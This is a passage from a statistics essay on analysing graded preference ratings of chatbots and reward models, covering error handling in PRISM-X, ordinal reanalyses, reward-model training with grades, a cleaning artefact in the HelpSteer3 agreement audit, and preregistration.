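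Adjusting for response length also changes the estimand. The fine-tuned chatbots wrote longer responses, and each extra 100 characters in the first response multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalised version's lead over the base model remained significant, while the pooled version's lead shrank much more. The unadjusted figure describes which chatbot people prefer as it is, while the adjusted one estimates which they would prefer if all the responses were equally long. The adjusted figure is useful for understanding the training, but it doesn't describe any chatbot in the study.

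### Six ways to handle failed responses

About 6.7% of the conversations in the PRISM-X study contained an error message in place of a response, and the pooled version had more of these errors than the others. An error in the first turn lowered a chatbot's rating by about 56 points. Kirk and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using six ways of handling the errors.

| Handling of errors | Pooled over base | Personalised over base | Gap |
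|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 2.26 | 6.30 | 4.04 |
| Adjust for any error | 3.30 | 6.21 | 2.91 |
| Adjust separately for first-turn and later errors | 4.33 | 5.78 | 1.45 |
| Remove the affected ratings | 5.33 | 6.23 | 0.90 |
| Remove every trial with an error | 5.55 | 6.23 | 0.68 |
| Remove every participant who saw an error | 5.79 | 6.20 | 0.41 |

Both fine-tuned versions beat the base model in every row, so that result is robust, as Kirk and colleagues conclude. The benefit of personalising is not robust to the choice of analysis. Its standard error is roughly 0.7 or 0.8 throughout, so the benefit is clearly significant in the first two rows, narrowly significant in the third, which is the main analysis, and well short of significance in the last three.

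The first row compares the chatbots as participants actually experienced them, errors included. The fifth row is better for comparing the quality of the responses, because it includes only cases where all four chatbots worked. It also avoids a side effect that Kirk and colleagues found, in which a first-turn error by one chatbot raised the ratings of the others by 1.7 points. On that basis, the ratings provide little evidence that learning from a person's own preferences adds anything to learning from everyone's. The first choices provide somewhat better evidence, because the personalised version's lead stayed at about 0.11 or more on the log-odds scale however the researchers handled the errors.

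### Reanalyses with ordinal models

Syiem and Velloso reanalysed two published studies with open data to show what ordinal models can add. Both studies use the same general kind of ratings as studies of AI preferences, though they are about other topics.

In the first study, participants learned to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality under one of four conditions, then rated the training's usefulness and answered nine questions about workload. The original paper used ANOVA and found no significant differences. The ordinal model also found none for usefulness, but it found two for workload. People who learned by watching an avatar of themselves reported less physical demand (p = 0.019) and more stress (p = 0.037) than people who did the task.

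This is weak evidence that the original conclusion was wrong. Syiem and Velloso ran 27 tests, three for each of nine questions, without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the tests were independent and no condition had any effect, at least two would come out significant about 40% of the time. The two analyses also tested different hypotheses. The original ANOVA tested whether any of the four groups differed, while the ordinal model compared each of three groups with the fourth.

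The assumption that ratings are equally spaced doesn't seem to explain the result for physical demand either. Syiem and Velloso mention in a footnote that a Kruskal–Wallis test on the same two groups found no significant difference. Like the ordinal model, that test uses only the order of the ratings, yet it agreed with the ANOVA.

In the second study, 30 people exercised along with a video on a screen whose height was fixed, adjusted by hand or adjusted automatically. Syiem and Velloso reproduced the original Friedman tests exactly, but not the significant pairwise differences, possibly because the original paper didn't specify how it corrected for multiple tests. Using an ordinal mixed model, they found that adjusting the screen by hand was more physically demanding than automatic adjustment (p = 0.008). They declined to compare this with the original result because the original analysis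 used weighted scores and theirs used raw ones.

One reanalysis changed two of ten results from non-significant to significant, and the other didn't test whether the conclusion changed. Neither reversed the direction of a published comparison. Reversals like the one in the film ratings are possible, but these two examples are no evidence that they are common.

### What grades add when training reward models

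Researchers can also test whether grades contain useful information by training reward models with and without them and comparing the results. Afsharrad and colleagues trained two reward models from Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2, one using only wins and losses and the other using an ordinal model of the grades. On RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models pick the better response, the first made 433 errors and the second made 282.

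The mistakes were also smaller. When the ordinal version scored the wrong response above the right one, the gap averaged 0.5, compared with 3.8 for the version without grades. Some of that difference probably comes from a penalty on large thresholds, which keeps the ordinal version's rewards on a smaller scale, so the number of errors is the safer comparison.

The main experiments compare ways of using grades. The ordinal model with symmetric thresholds had the best average score in seven of 12 combinations of dataset, language model and benchmark. In four of the other five, the best method used numbers that developers set by hand, such as weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the three strengths. Learning the thresholds from the data seems to help on the whole, but hand-set numbers often do well enough.

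Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, assign no numbers to the grades. Their method sorts small groups of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, then uses only the order within each group to train the reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps in reward. They tested three signals of strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four judgments of each comparison, collected from 227 crowd workers who marked each preference as slight or clear.

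Agreement among the four raters was the most useful signal. Using it raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over a standard Bradley–Terry reward model and matched that model's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons. Stated strength added only 0.6 points (p = 0.414), and response time performed poorly.

Asking raters for grades may still be useful. Agreement draws on four people's answers, while a stated strength comes from one person who had only two options. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that their method can learn only from groups that contain both slight and clear preferences, which limited how much of the data it could use. Agreement also costs more to measure, because a developer has to pay four people per comparison, whereas a grade takes one extra click. A fairer test would give both methods the same budget.

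### Does a strong preference predict agreement?

Khorasani and colleagues looked for a link in HelpSteer3 between the strength of raters' preferences and their agreement with each other. They held out one rater's answer at a time and kept the cases where all the other raters had chosen the same side. They then checked whether the held-out rater's likelihood of agreeing varied with the average strength of the others' preferences, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better).

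| Average strength of the other raters | Held-out answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 3.65 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.98 to 4.32. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that strength labels contain relevant information, but add that the audit doesn't show that the grades are equally spaced.

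However, HelpSteer3's cleaning rule guarantees the two rows of 100%. The rule dropped comparisons whose three grades differed by more than two points. If two raters give 1 and the third gives −1, the grades differ by exactly two points and the comparison is kept. If either of the first two gives 2 or 3, a third rater who prefers the other response is at least three points away, and the comparison is dropped. A disagreement can therefore remain in the data only when both of the other raters had a slight preference.

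The counts in the audit fit this explanation exactly. The audit drew 7,165 held-out answers from 2,467 comparisons. A unanimous comparison contributes three answers and a two-to-one split contributes one, so there must have been 2,349 unanimous comparisons and 118 splits. Subtracting 118 disagreements from 3,236 answers leaves 96.35% of them, the figure in the first row. Strong preferences may well predict agreement among raters, but testing that requires the grades from before the cleaning.

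### Why better prediction doesn't prove equal spacing

Even if training with margins of 1, 2 and 3 produces a better model, the grades may not be equally spaced. A benchmark such as RewardBench checks only whether the reward model picks the right response. Any margins that grow with the strength of the preference could help it do that, whether they are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 10.

Two results suggest that these benchmarks are insensitive to the spacing between grades. Kaufmann and colleagues improved accuracy using only the order of the preferences. Afsharrad and colleagues moved every training label by one grade, and average RewardBench scores barely changed, ranging from 0.808 to 0.846 compared with 0.843 for the original labels. A good score is therefore not evidence that the grades are the right distance apart.

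A proper test would vary the spacing and keep everything else the same. Khorasani and colleagues tried five sets of margins in one tuning experiment, but they scaled all three margins together, so the ratio stayed at 1 to 2 to 3. A researcher could compare that ratio with several others and check which best predicts new raters' grades. Even then, the best ratio would depend on the assumed shape of the latent distribution.

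### Reporting every defensible analysis

When several choices are reasonable, researchers can run a multiverse analysis, which repeats the analysis under every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. For example, two ways of treating ties, three ways of scoring grades and two exclusion rules make 12 analyses. PRISM-X does this on a small scale by handling errors in six ways. The lead over the base model is robust to this choice, but the gap between the two fine-tuned versions is not.

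The analyses in a multiverse have to be defensible, though. A t-test that treats linked answers as independent doesn't belong there just because it is easy to run. If half the analyses share the same mistake, the number of significant results is misleading.

Researchers also shouldn't average results that estimate different quantities. In the example with 400 raters, the new model's share of wins minus its share of losses is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and its mean grade is −0.2. Their average is zero, which suggests that the models are level, although the new model is clearly ahead on wins and clearly behind on mean grade. The gaps of 4.04 and 0.68 in PRISM-X shouldn't be averaged either, because only one includes the effect of broken responses. It makes more sense to group the analyses by estimand and compare results only within each group.

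Preregistration deals with a related problem, which is that researchers who try several analyses may report the one they like best. Suppose that two models are equally good and a team tests the strong preferences and the weak preferences separately, on independent answers. If it reports whichever result is significant, its false positive rate is almost 10% instead of 5%. A plan published in advance prevents this by naming one main analysis. For graded comparisons, it should specify:

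- the estimand, including which raters and prompts the claim covers;
- the value of each grade, if the analysis uses a mean;
- what happens to ties, weak preferences and failed responses;
- the rules for excluding raters;
- the statistical model, the correction for multiple tests, and a fallback if the model doesn't converge.

The team can still run other analyses, as long as it labels them as additions to the plan.

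Setting an analysis plan in advance can't repair a problem already in the data when researchers receive them. Khorasani and colleagues fixed their strength categories and criteria for success in advance, and the audit met those criteria, but the cleaning rule had already removed the comparisons that could have contradicted the result. Dataset creators can prevent this by releasing every rater's original grade along with the cleaned data.
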